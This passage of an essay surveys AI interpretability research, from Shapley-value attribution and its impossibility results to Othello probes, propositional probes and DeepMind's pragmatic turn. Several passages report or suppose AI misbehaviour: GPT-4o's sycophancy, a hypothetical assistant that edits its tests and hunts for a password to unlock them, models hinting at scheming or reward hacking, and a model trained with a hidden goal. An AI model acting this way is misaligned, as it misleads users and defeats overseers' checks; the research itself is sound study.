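The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Suppose a loan model uses only income and postcode, and gives these scores:

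| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Income only | 0.5 |
| Postcode only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

We add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much each raises the score. If income comes first, it adds 0.3, and postcode then adds 0.4. If postcode comes first, it adds 0.2, and income then adds 0.5. A feature's Shapley value is its average over the orders:

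- income: (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4
- postcode: (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3

The two values sum to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. They always sum to the full difference, because adding the features one at a time, in any order, takes the score with no features to the score with all of them.

SHAP, a popular family of tools, applies this idea to trained models. A network can't run without a value for income, so to treat income as unknown, SHAP runs the network with income values from a baseline, usually the training data, and averages the outputs. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so for images the tools have to approximate, for instance by blocking out pixels in groups.

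Even in this small example, the Shapley values do not show whether the features interact. Income alone adds 0.3 and postcode alone adds 0.2. The other 0.2 appears only when the model has both, and the method splits it equally between them. In a second model that scores 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 in the same four cases, income always adds 0.4 and postcode always adds 0.3. Its features do not interact, but its Shapley values are the same as the first model's. If the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.55, income alone is enough under the second model but not under the first.

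### Where attribution fails

A saliency map scores how much each pixel contributes to a network's output, much as Shapley values score inputs such as income and postcode, although many versions use the network's gradients and so require access to its weights. These maps were popular partly because they highlighted the parts of a picture that a person would have chosen. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe an early check in which researchers set layers of a network to random values and found that the maps barely changed. One method, guided backpropagation, produced similar maps for a trained network and a random one, so its maps cannot be explaining what the trained network has learned.

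A failed check counts only against the method that fails it, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, about methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

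The problem appears even in a model with only one feature. Suppose a baseline income of £20,000 scores 0.2, and an applicant earning £40,000 scores 0.5. Completeness alone gives income an attribution of 0.3. In one model, the score rises steadily with income and keeps rising above £40,000. In another, it climbs to 0.6 at £35,000 and then falls, passing 0.5 at £40,000. Income gets 0.3 in both, but a small pay rise would raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second.

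Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this can happen for any two ways a flexible model might behave near an input. One can always bend the model further away, where the baseline lies, until the attribution takes whatever value one likes. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model has some property, such as a score that rises with income. Call the test's *sensitivity* the lowest probability, over all models with the property, that the test detects it. Call its *specificity* the lowest probability, over all models without the property, that the test correctly finds it absent. Then

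specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so in the worst case no test of this kind beats guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks are better behaved than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attribution methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether small changes to the feature would affect the output much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the input, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. These results matter because people use attribution methods to draw such conclusions. In one study of cancer trials, researchers made the unsupported inference that certain eligibility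 criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's estimate of how well patients survived.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In their example, they test whether changing the ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5% affects the output by more than 1%. Provided the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is no use for a whole photograph. But it does answer a specific question about behaviour. The theorem is therefore a reason not to summarise behaviour in one number per feature, but it is not a reason to give up explaining behaviour.

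Researchers have since proposed other summaries. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a further impossibility proof, which applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that credit groups of features instead of single ones. In the loan example, income and postcode would together get 0.7, which avoids having to split their joint effect but would tell a regulator little about the effect of postcode.

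Correlated features can also make explanations change when a model is retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a lender that retrains the same model on the same data with a different random seed. If income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information, one version may rely mainly on the first and the next version on the second. A faithful ranking of the features then has to change between versions, and so does the main reason the lender gives for refusing someone. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order is unstable. Their preprint calls for some caution because it says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP has both, but the basic point about retraining doesn't depend on that mistake. However, an average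 over 25 models describes what such models tend to do, which may not match what the model that refused the applicant did. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) offers a measure of how reliable explanations are and proves that even exact Shapley values can break one of its requirements, which concerns redundant features.

### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott want interpretability to begin with high-level regularities. They argue that large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists, similarly, forecast the weather without tracking individual molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and the model would probably not need to be so large if a paragraph could capture what they do.

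Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the results of research on mechanisms up to early 2025. Researchers thought they had found what a neuron in the language model BERT responds to, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but the components it identified explained less when the question's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

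Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that accompany a trait such as honesty, and then strengthen or suppress those patterns. Like the study of behaviour, this method starts with a trait of the whole system, but it isn't purely behavioural because it reads and edits activations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from size also causes problems for behavioural explanations. A short rule about what a model does will leave out unusual cases, just as a short account of its circuits will, and they warn that risks often arise in unusual cases. A behavioural researcher can keep testing for exceptions, but including them makes the explanation longer too.

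Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers several doubts of this kind. He rejects the claim that networks are too complex to understand, because they are deterministic systems that people built and so should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. He answers the claim that looking inside has never improved a model by citing an attribution method from 2013, which its inventors used to build a leading image classifier, and several later designs that drew on discoveries about attention. Some sceptics also object that simple methods with more computing power always beat clever designs in the end. Potts replies that studying a model can also reveal which simple methods will scale, as it did when researchers found better ways for transformers to represent word order. He counts a good deal of informal analysis as interpretability,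 which makes successes easier to find. He mostly agrees with the sceptics about safety, and his main example is an episode from the spring of 2025.

### The sycophancy of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints, including that the model had supported users' delusions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists further steps, including changes to training and to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

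Potts observes that, on the public record, nobody needed to find a circuit for any of this. People noticed the problem in the model's replies, and OpenAI looked for the causes by informal analysis. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the incident a personality bug and compared the company's longer account, which explains how it trains and tests updates, to the report engineers write after an outage. The standard the model failed to meet was also about behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy.

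The case supports the behavioural view, with some limits. The quickest remedy was to restore the previous version, which required no explanation of any kind. OpenAI had also released the update to a service with about 500 million weekly users, even though the fault was plain in the model's behaviour. If Potts had to judge a model's risks today, he would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

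### A machine that looks up its answers

The behavioural view began from the idea that if two systems behave alike, no difference between them matters. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that this is false of intelligence, because whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. He imagined programmers writing out every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing, an enormous but finite number, and storing them all in a machine. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as an intelligent person's, but it produces them only by looking them up.

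A behaviourist can reply that no real system could be such a table. Suppose the person had only ten sensible things to type at each turn. After 50 turns, the table would need entries for 10⁵⁰ different conversations, which is roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. So if a system of realistic size can handle conversations in general, it must use a more compact method than looking up whole replies, and we can know this without examining its internals.

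That is a good inference, but it relies on a fact about the system's size as well as on its behaviour. It also does not refute Block's conclusion, because a claim about what intelligence is has to hold for conceivable machines as well as real ones.

The reply is weakest for small tasks, because a table of all the answers can easily exist. Addition modulo 101 has only 10,201 possible questions, so a network that had memorised every answer could give the same outputs as the one that adds with waves. A language model can also store the answers to well-known test questions and work out the rest, which is why Hagendorff and colleagues insist on new questions.

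The difference between the two addition networks matters to someone who plans to modify one, but not to someone who only wants correct sums. Changing one entry in the memorised table makes one answer wrong, while removing one of the waves reduces the margin between right and wrong answers for all the sums. A behaviourist could count this difference as a fact about the behaviour of the modified networks, but nobody could have predicted it from the answers the two networks gave before they were modified.

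## The case for explaining in terms of beliefs, goals and other attitudes

When someone walks into the kitchen at noon, we can explain it by saying that she wants lunch and thinks there is food there. We don't need to know her well or understand how her brain works. Chalmers argues that people will need such explanations for AI systems too, because they will want to know what a system takes to be true and what it is trying to do.

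Suppose a researcher finds that features for *kill* and *humans* are both active in a language model. This doesn't show whether the model is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so the researcher needs to identify the whole proposition. The researcher also needs to know the model's attitude to that proposition. For example, if a model that assesses loans represents the proposition that banks often refuse people from a certain group, it may have learned a fact about banks, be supposing this for the sake of argument, or have such refusals as a goal. A bank would want to withdraw the model in the last case but not necessarily in the others.

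Features from sparse autoencoders raise the same problem. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find features in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Another is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The feature might therefore encode the concept of sycophancy, mark a tendency in the model's behaviour, or encode the goal of flattering the user, and we can't tell which from its label.

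### Thought logging

Chalmers wants researchers to build systems that would produce thought logs like his chess example, working out an AI system's attitudes from the computational facts about it. An invented log for an assistant that books travel might look like this:

| Time | Attitude | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal | The user gets to Rome by Friday as cheaply as possible. |
| 2 | Supposition | The user leaves on Wednesday. |
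| 3 | Judgement (credence 0.9) | If the user leaves on Wednesday, the train is cheapest. |
| 4 | Goal | I book the Wednesday train. |

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A log of concepts alone would contain little more than *Rome*, *Wednesday* and *train*. In a fuller version, "reason logging" would link the decision to book the train to the entries that led to it, and "mechanism logging" would identify the parts of the network responsible for each entry.

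A system may have too many attitudes to list. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or cats can fly, and we could replace "cats can fly" with any other claim. One way to shorten the list is to separate stored attitudes from active ones. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France but isn't thinking about it. In a neural network, the weights would encode stored attitudes and the activations would encode active ones. A log of the system's attitudes could then include only the active ones, or only those that meet some test of importance.

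An experiment from 2022 shows why stored attitudes are difficult to identify. Researchers found a middle layer of the language model GPT-J important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted its weights until the model's output was "Rome". The altered model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as someone who had changed their mind might give. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could complete both prompts, so the researchers seem to have changed something narrower than a belief.

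Models that write out a chain of thought already produce something like a thought log in plain sentences. However, these sentences are often inaccurate about how the model reached its answer, and they are likely to leave out attitudes that mattered. Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades of work.

### Radical interpretation and the intentional stance

Philosophers worked on a similar task long before language models existed. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asked how we could come to understand a speaker whose language we didn't know. We can observe only the speaker's behaviour, in particular which sentences he accepts in which circumstances. Whether he accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes, so we can't work out either without assuming something about the other. Davidson proposed assuming that the speaker is right about most things.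 If he accepts a certain sentence when it is raining and rejects it when it isn't, we can take the sentence to mean that it is raining, and allow that he is sometimes mistaken.

David Lewis replied in 1974 with a paper of the same title, in which the interpreter has far more evidence. Lewis asks us to imagine knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and having to work out his beliefs, desires and the meaning of his words. Lewis also relied on general principles about people. Karl should mostly believe what his experience gives him reason to believe, and his beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does.

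The extra evidence matters for a machine like the one Block imagined, which looks up every reply in a table. An interpreter who had only its behaviour would have to ascribe to it the same attitudes as to a person who talked the same way, whereas one with Lewis's evidence could treat the two differently. Lewis acknowledged that nobody could carry out his task in practice, because we don't know enough about Karl's brain. As Chalmers observes, we are much better placed with a neural network, since researchers can access all its weights and activations and run it on any input. But they still lack a reliable way to infer attitudes from these facts.

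Daniel Dennett thought an interpreter could often ignore how a system works internally. An interpreter who takes what Dennett called the intentional stance assumes that the system has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. In his view, if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour in a wide range of situations, the system really has beliefs and desires.

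In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett answered the objection that this treats a useful fiction as true. He argued that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing them point by point. One of his examples was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Five cells that are on, in the right arrangement, form a "glider", which moves one square diagonally every four steps. We can therefore predict that it will move 1,000 squares diagonally in 4,000 steps, without applying the rules to every cell 4,000 times. This prediction fails if the glider hits something, but it takes much less work. Dennett thought that we accept the same kind of risk to save work when we predict what people will do from what they believe and want.

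Dennett also accepted that two sets of attributions could predict a system's behaviour about equally well and still differ in some cases. He thought there might then be no fact about which was right. Leela's network may be an example, since its forecasts and its choice of moves suggest different expectations. A researcher who can look inside the network at least has more evidence for choosing between the two descriptions.

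### Information and use

To read attitudes off a network's activations, we have to say what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, such as cats, and notes that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. After finding the vehicle, we can still ask why its content should be cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

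Most philosophical accounts of what a state represents rely on one or both of two principles, which also underlie the first two of Harding's criteria. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under suitable conditions. According to the use principle, it represents what the system uses it to deal with. Chalmers notes that researchers who train probes rely on the information principle, and those who intervene on activations rely on the use principle.

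Each principle has problems on its own. The information principle relies on correlations, which are easy to find and change with the conditions. The image models mentioned earlier identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. In the training pictures, the relevant activations correlate well with the fish, but in a wider range of pictures they would probably correlate better with hands. Whether we say they represent fish or fingers depends on which pictures we count. The information principle also works badly for abstract ideas such as addition and democracy. The use principle works better for those, but several contents can often fit the same use. Many philosophers therefore combine the two.

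The use principle is especially important for goals. Roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. To apply this definition, we already need some idea of what the system believes. Davidson faced a similar difficulty with meaning and belief. This difficulty is one reason researchers have made more progress with belief-like states than with goals.

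### The network that learned Othello

The Othello network mentioned earlier is the best-known example of belief-like states in a network. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change several discs, and the legal moves depend on the colours of all the discs on the board.

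Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, and the network had to predict the next one. The training data did not include the rules or the state of the board. Before training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time, and after training this fell to 0.01%. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network on data that left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On the omitted games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

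Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Their best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. These probes were small neural networks themselves, so they may have been computing part of the answer rather than just reading it from the activations. Linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time.

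Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on a network that predicts Othello moves, to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. At the best layer these probes were right 99.6% of the time, whereas linear probes for black and white never got above 75%. The colour probes did worse because black discs belong to the player about to move on odd-numbered moves and to the opponent on even-numbered ones, and a linear probe can't reverse its rule from one move to the next. So a researcher can test for a natural-sounding proposition, such as "there is a black disc on e4", and miss the closely related one that the network encodes more simply.

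To find out whether the network used this information, both groups changed it. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because that would trap the white disc. If the white disc were black, this row would no longer make the move legal. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, then let the network finish its calculation. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal ones and the legal ones it had missed. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the network's predictions without the intervention were scored the same way. The method worked just as well on 1,000 altered boards that could never arise in a legal game. Nanda and colleagues got similar results simply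 by adding a vector to the activations, such as the direction for "mine" on a particular square.

By the standards of both principles, this is strong evidence, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats the experiments as showing that the network maintains an internal representation of the board. The finding is also not limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that their internal representations of the game were very similar. After training on all the random games, the models failed to produce a legal move less than 0.1% of the time, but failed to produce two in a row between 2.8% and 6.2% of the time.

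*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later work as showing that the network updates its model of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. This is probably too simple for the second half of a game, where Nanda and colleagues found that the right moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could. One explanation they suggest is that when few squares are empty, the network can use shortcuts that don't require the whole board. Yet altering the network's model of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it appears to use both the model and the shortcuts.

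A harder test is whether a network uses the board when it learns a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained several kinds of network on Othello, then briefly trained them to predict a random label of 0 or 1 assigned to each board position. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that learns in terms of boards should give those sequences the same label. It should also tend to distinguish different boards. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, while a transformer that had never learned Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The networks trained on Othello were especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves.

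Human beliefs aren't usually tied to one task in this way. Someone who knows where the discs are can choose a move, count the black ones or describe the board to a friend. Vafa and colleagues' results don't overturn the earlier ones, because they trained their own networks and because a network can have a representation even if further training doesn't make good use of it. But their results are a reason to ascribe less to the Othello network. While predicting moves, it has states that work like beliefs about who holds which square, and it would be rash to expect those states to do everything that a player's beliefs do.

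The same researchers trained a transformer that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they trained it further to give the force acting on a planet, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Its accurate orbit predictions would therefore have been a poor reason to say it believed Newton's law.

### Does the Othello network want anything?

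The main Othello network learned from random games, so its training did not reward winning. Saying that it wants to make legal moves adds little, because this just restates what it was trained to do. The use principle does seem to support the attribution, since after an intervention the network chooses moves that would be legal if the altered board were real. But the interventions changed the network's representation of the board. To find a represented goal, researchers would have to keep that representation fixed and change some other state so that the network began to choose, say, moves that lose quickly.

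Li and colleagues did find a hint of what their networks were for. They altered each square in turn and measured how much this changed the probability of the predicted move. In the network trained on random games, mostly the squares that made the move legal mattered. In another network, trained on games between expert players, many other squares mattered too. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player could guess from a map of these effects what the first network was trained to do. However, the second network was also trained to predict moves, and predicting the moves of players who are trying to win is different from trying to win.

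Chalmers considers this a general weakness of probes. Researchers need correctly labelled examples to train one. They can use the rules of Othello to work out the state of the board after any sequence of moves, but they have no comparable way to determine a network's goals before training the probe.

### Probes for whole propositions

Researchers have also tried to read propositions from models trained on ordinary language. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports early work in which probes tested for facts about small worlds described in text, such as the contents of a particular beaker. Testing each proposition separately soon becomes impractical, because 100 names and 100 countries already give 10,000 propositions of the form "this person lives in that country".

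Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, avoided this by reading names and countries separately and then working out which belonged together. They relied on an earlier discovery that a model's activation for a word contains a part for the word itself and a part that links it to other words. If a text says that Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, we can write:

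activation at "Alice" = *f*(Alice) + *b*(0)

activation at "Laos" = *g*(Laos) + *c*(0)

activation at "Bob" = *f*(Bob) + *b*(1)

activation at "Peru" = *g*(Peru) + *c*(1)

The vector *b*(0) matches *c*(0), and *b*(1) matches *c*(1). If a researcher swaps *b*(0) and *b*(1), the model answers as though Alice lived in Peru and Bob in Laos.

To use this for reading propositions, Feng and colleagues had to find which directions in activation space link a name to its country. They first moved the linking parts to their midpoint, so the model could no longer match people to countries and gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5. Then they calculated which small changes to the two activations would together raise that probability. Once they had the directions, they used one probe to find the names and another to find the countries, and a program assigned each country to the name it matched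 best.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on sentences made from simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, with scores within 10% of those obtained by asking the model directly. When inserted instructions, a hidden trigger from training, or gender stereotypes made the model answer wrongly, the propositions that the probes extracted matched the text better than the model's answers did. This suggests that the model had registered the text correctly and then answered as if it hadn't, which is the sort of thing we want to learn by attributing attitudes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which probes sometimes read the right pairing from a model that had just given the wrong one.

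These probes assigned the relation based on the kind of word, so a country always went with "lives in". That isn't enough for a text in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts like this in two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. They found that the activation for each city encodes both the person and the relation that the city goes with. Along two directions in activation space, the cities form a grid, with one row for each person and one column for each relation. Shifting activations from one cell towards another made the model more likely to give the answer matching the second cell, while shifts in random directions had little or no effect. On a test for gender stereotypes taken from Feng and colleagues, the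 new method identified the right person about 95% of the time, more often than the original probes did. However, the texts were artificial, and Dai and colleagues don't claim that the model always uses the grid.

Even these probes don't draw the distinctions that Chalmers started with. The procedure of Feng and colleagues has no step for negation. It assigns Laos to the best-matching name, so it would presumably extract the same pair from "Alice has never lived in Laos" as from "Alice lives in Laos". These sentences differ in the same way as "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". The procedure also doesn't identify an attitude. At best, it shows that the model has registered what a text says, whether the text is a news report, a novel or a lie that the model has recognised as one.

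A changing situation is harder still to read from a model's activations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on texts in which objects move in and out of boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activations at the end of the text did not consistently encode what was in all the boxes. To build a thought log, researchers would therefore have to piece the situation together from activations at different points in the text, if the information is there at all.

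### Objections to explaining AI systems by their attitudes

Chalmers argues that explaining AI systems in terms of attitudes requires only "generalised" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70 without having a mind. This is his reply to the many people who would object that AI systems can't believe or want anything because they have no minds, or because they lack something that belief requires, such as consciousness or understanding. On this view, researchers can log an AI system's goals and models of the world without settling whether it has beliefs and desires in the full sense. However, we learn little about a system just by attributing such an attitude to it. We can explain a thermostat well by describing its switch, so talk of goals is useful only for systems where it helps us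 predict things that are otherwise hard to predict.

The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude notions from everyday psychology, and that a mature science should replace them. The worry is more pressing for AI systems, which are much less like us than other people are. Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to refine these notions or invent new ones. He also counts representations that are more like maps than sentences, such as a mouse's representation of places, as generalised attitudes. The Othello network's representation of the board would fit that description. But he expects to keep the principle that a system that wants something will tend to do what it believes will bring it about, because this is part of what believing and wanting are. If he is right, then when a system persistently fails to act this way, we can't keep attributing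 those beliefs and desires to it on the grounds that its psychology is just different from ours.

Attitudes may be worth including in an explanation even if, as some critics will say, a complete description of the algorithm and the inputs would in principle be enough to predict everything the system does. Chalmers agrees that such a description may often predict better. But people might not be able to understand it, it wouldn't give the system's reasons, and it could miss patterns that matter. Suppose an AI system is asked to make a computer program pass a test. It edits the program, and when that fails, it tries to edit the test. When it finds the test locked, it looks for a password. The three actions look different and may depend on different circuits, but they all make sense if the system's goal is to get a passing result by any means. Someone who ascribes that goal can also expect a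 fourth attempt. The explanation only works if the system does have that goal, and one that merely wanted to be helpful might have stopped and asked for advice.

The last objection is that we can't find out what a state is about by examining the system alone. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its seas is a different chemical that looks and behaves like water. A person there could be our exact double on the inside, but we think about water when we think about the sea, and our double doesn't. If Putnam is right, a log based only on weights and activations will leave out part of what a system's attitudes are about.

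Chalmers offers researchers two ways to handle content that depends on a system's environment. They can include facts about the environment in their evidence, or they can settle for "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system. In practice, they can often replace a word like "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" and lose very little. The Othello network, for example, never encountered a disc, and training would have given it the same weights if the same lists of squares had come from a game played with coins showing heads or tails. Its activations alone therefore can't be about black and white discs, but they can still encode which squares the player about to move holds, which is enough to predict the network's moves. When a language model answers questions about a real person, we may also want to know whether its beliefs are true, and that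 requires knowing which person its beliefs are about.

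## The case for letting the practical purpose choose the target

Each of the three targets suits some problems better than others. CLIP's neurons help explain why the model can misclassify an apple with a written label stuck to it. A refused loan applicant needs to know what would have changed the decision. Someone who supervises an assistant that tampers with its own tests wants to know what the assistant is trying to achieve. Some researchers conclude that no target deserves priority. They start from a problem, look for whatever kind of explanation would help solve it, and judge the explanation by its results.

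The main argument for this view is that explaining a network has no natural end. A researcher who wants to understand a network completely can always study another neuron, and has little reason to pick one over the next. A practical problem lets the researcher ignore whatever doesn't bear on it and stop once it is solved. It also provides a check on the explanation, because an account that lets us fix something we couldn't fix before is harder to find than one that only sounds right.

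### Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda and seven colleagues set out this view on 1 December 2025 in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had tried to reverse-engineer networks completely and was disappointed by how little progress it and others had made. They now work on problems they think must be solved for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) to go well. They still want some researchers to pursue ambitious reverse engineering, which they call one bet among several. But they think the next researcher to choose a project will usually do more good by working on a practical problem in a current model.

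The older programme had practical aims too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the hope of finding the circuits responsible for faults such as dishonesty and bias, and then redesigning them. Under that plan, researchers would first understand the network and then put that understanding to use. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda, who helped found the field, now considers its most ambitious vision probably dead.

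Some of the team's reasons are technical. Superposition and components that compensate for one another still hinder reverse engineering. Language models also increasingly work in long series of steps, writing text, calling other programs and reading the results, so there is far more to explain than a single pass through the network. Current models have also become better subjects for practical research. Some show hints of scheming, or find ways to earn a reward without doing the task. Researchers can also deliberately train a particular flaw into a model, so that they know the right answer when they test their methods on it.

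One of these reasons may be weaker than it looked in 2025. In an essay reported by thezvi, Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons of early models to several ordinary and mostly fixable problems instead of superposition. If he is right, networks may be easier to divide into parts, but researchers would still face compensating components and long series of steps.

### Proxy tasks

The problems that matter most to the team concern future AI systems, which nobody can study yet. The team therefore uses proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on current models that track progress towards the real goal. When choosing a proxy task, researchers should ask whether success would make them more confident that they were closer to that goal.

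Suppose the purpose is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Chalmers had pointed out that researchers have no reliable way to label a network's goals in advance, but the experiment avoids this difficulty because Marks and colleagues chose the goal themselves. It is still an imperfect proxy. The investigators had a set of documents that included some obviously suspicious ones from the model's training, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search, which would be little help in finding a goal that nobody had planted.

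A proxy task can also test whether researchers understand something. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whose project the team supervised, wanted to know what a language model learns when further training turns it into a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought. They compared the probabilities that the original model and the reasoning model gave to each token in text written by the reasoning model. Large differences were rare and came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and goes back over its work. Once the original model had the first word of such a sentence, it could continue quite well. This suggested that it could already backtrack, and that further training had mostly taught it when to do so.

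To test this, Venhoff and Arcuschin built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This suggests that the original model could already backtrack, since the signals would otherwise have helped it little.

The Google DeepMind team also supports curiosity-driven projects that start without a task, but it sets a time limit, ideally about two weeks, after which the researchers look for a task that would test what they have found. Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, finds such tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. In one project he supervised, Christina Lu and others spent a month or two on the vague question of what "the Assistant" is, meaning the character that a chatbot plays. They found that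 the direction along which the activations varied most seemed to correspond to this character. Only then did they ask the practical question of whether keeping the activations high in that direction would make a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. The Google DeepMind team accepts that the project might have failed if the group had begun by looking for a task.

### What sparse autoencoders were good for

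The team came to its view mainly through particular projects, and Nanda began with case studies in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared. The most important evidence came from the team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers hoped autoencoders would let them rewrite any activation in a form people could read. They measured progress by how few features each rewritten activation used and how much worse the model did when it ran on the rewritten activations instead of its own.

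Suppose a model's average prediction error, or loss, is normally 2.0. It rises to 6.0 if we blank out the activations in one layer, and to 2.1 if we replace them with the autoencoder's version. The autoencoder therefore recovers 3.9 of the 4.0 points, or 97.5%. A better design might recover 98% with the same number of features. But it was unclear how much such an improvement mattered, because the model might need the missing 2% for the behaviour that someone wanted to explain. The team now thinks it made serious tactical errors by relying on such measures. After six months, it had learned little about whether autoencoders could make activations readable.

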